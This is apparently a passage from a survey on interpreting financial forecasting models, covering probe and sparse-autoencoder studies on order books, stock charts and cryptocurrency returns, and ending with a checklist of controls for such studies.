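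The limited variety of the data may also have been a problem. Two decades of daily US data contain only a few major crises, however many stocks the researchers include. In simulated order books, Acero kept the amount of training data fixed and changed the number of distinct market settings it came from. A probe read one of the simulator's parameters better from the trained network than from an untrained one only when there were more than 16 settings. These settings are not the same as bull and bear markets, however.

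Features can pass similar controls in a state-space model that has learned more. In Mohl and colleagues' model, the order-flow signal differed clearly between layers and was nearly absent from an untrained copy. The probe recovered the signal best at layer 3, recovered almost none of it in the middle layers, and explained 16% of its variation at the second-to-last layer. More flexible probes gave the same pattern, so the middle layers were not simply storing the signal in a nonlinear form. The researchers leave sparse autoencoders to future work.

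### Other dictionaries learned from prices

Chen and colleagues' chart-reading transformer did predict returns, which makes its SAE features more informative. They trained the SAE on charts from before 2001 and tested it on later ones, so later returns could not influence the dictionary. They measured how much each group of features mattered by removing the stocks that activated it most strongly, up to 10% of the market. The largest drop in the Sharpe ratio was 7%, from 6.37 to 5.90, when they removed stocks with an isolated upward spike. Removing stocks with an accelerating downtrend raised the ratio to 6.64.

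Shifting the description of every current chart away from a feature had a much larger effect, with the Sharpe ratio falling as low as 2.32 for a high-volatility feature. The two tests measure different things, because removing some stocks leaves the other forecasts unchanged, while shifting the descriptions can change all of them.

The names of these features are less well supported. The researchers called feature 16,299 "Sustained Uptrend" when they started from the features. When they started from patterns in the finance literature, they matched it to "Discrete Winner", a stock whose gains came in a few large jumps. A steady rise differs from a few jumps, so at least one name is probably too specific. Testing the feature on charts with the same total gain but different numbers of jumps would show which description fits better.

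Han and Qu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as Implicit Diversification Regularisers for Cross-Sectional Cryptocurrency Returns*, tested whether an SAE finds the same features each time it is trained. They trained it directly on the daily returns of 433 cryptocurrencies, without a forecasting model in between. Each of its 64 features was a weighted combination of the coins. They repeated the training from five random starting points and matched the features from every two runs as closely as possible.

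Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, averaged 0.13 across the matches, compared with about 0.12 for random dictionaries. The best of the 3,200 matches reached only 0.23. Yet portfolios built from the SAEs' output consistently had lower volatility than those from a standard linear method. Different features had produced similar behaviour, as in the example of two networks with the same forecast. The features within one run could still be meaningful, or the runs could have divided a larger shared set of directions differently.

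Han and Qu also asked a language model to name each feature based on the coins with the largest weights. Its average confidence was 0.82 for the SAE features and 0.81 for random combinations of coins. In both cases, at least 88% of the names referred to momentum, volatility or liquidity. These terms are so broad in finance that a language model can apply them to almost anything.

### A checklist for studies of market models

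Roy and colleagues recommend the first four of these controls. The others address problems that appeared in their study or the related ones.

1. Test with a label built from data that the model did not receive. In their FinRegimeBench study, Han and Qu checked how closely regime labels matched a simple grouping of days by volatility. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, a label based on bond volatility scored 0.37 and one based on a recession indicator scored −0.02.
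2. Remove the variables that define the label from the model's inputs, along with close substitutes.
3. Train the model without any task that uses the label.
4. Repeat the whole analysis on an untrained copy, including training new SAEs and naming their features.
5. Check that a simple method can partly predict the label from the raw inputs, and compare its score with that of the features. If researchers have no suitable label for real data, they can use a simulated market in which they know the true state, as Acero and Huang and Wang did.
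6. Select features without using the label, and count separate market episodes, not overlapping windows, when judging significance.
7. Train both the model and the SAE from several random starting points, and check whether the same features return.
8. Measure the model's forecasting skill before looking for the features behind it.
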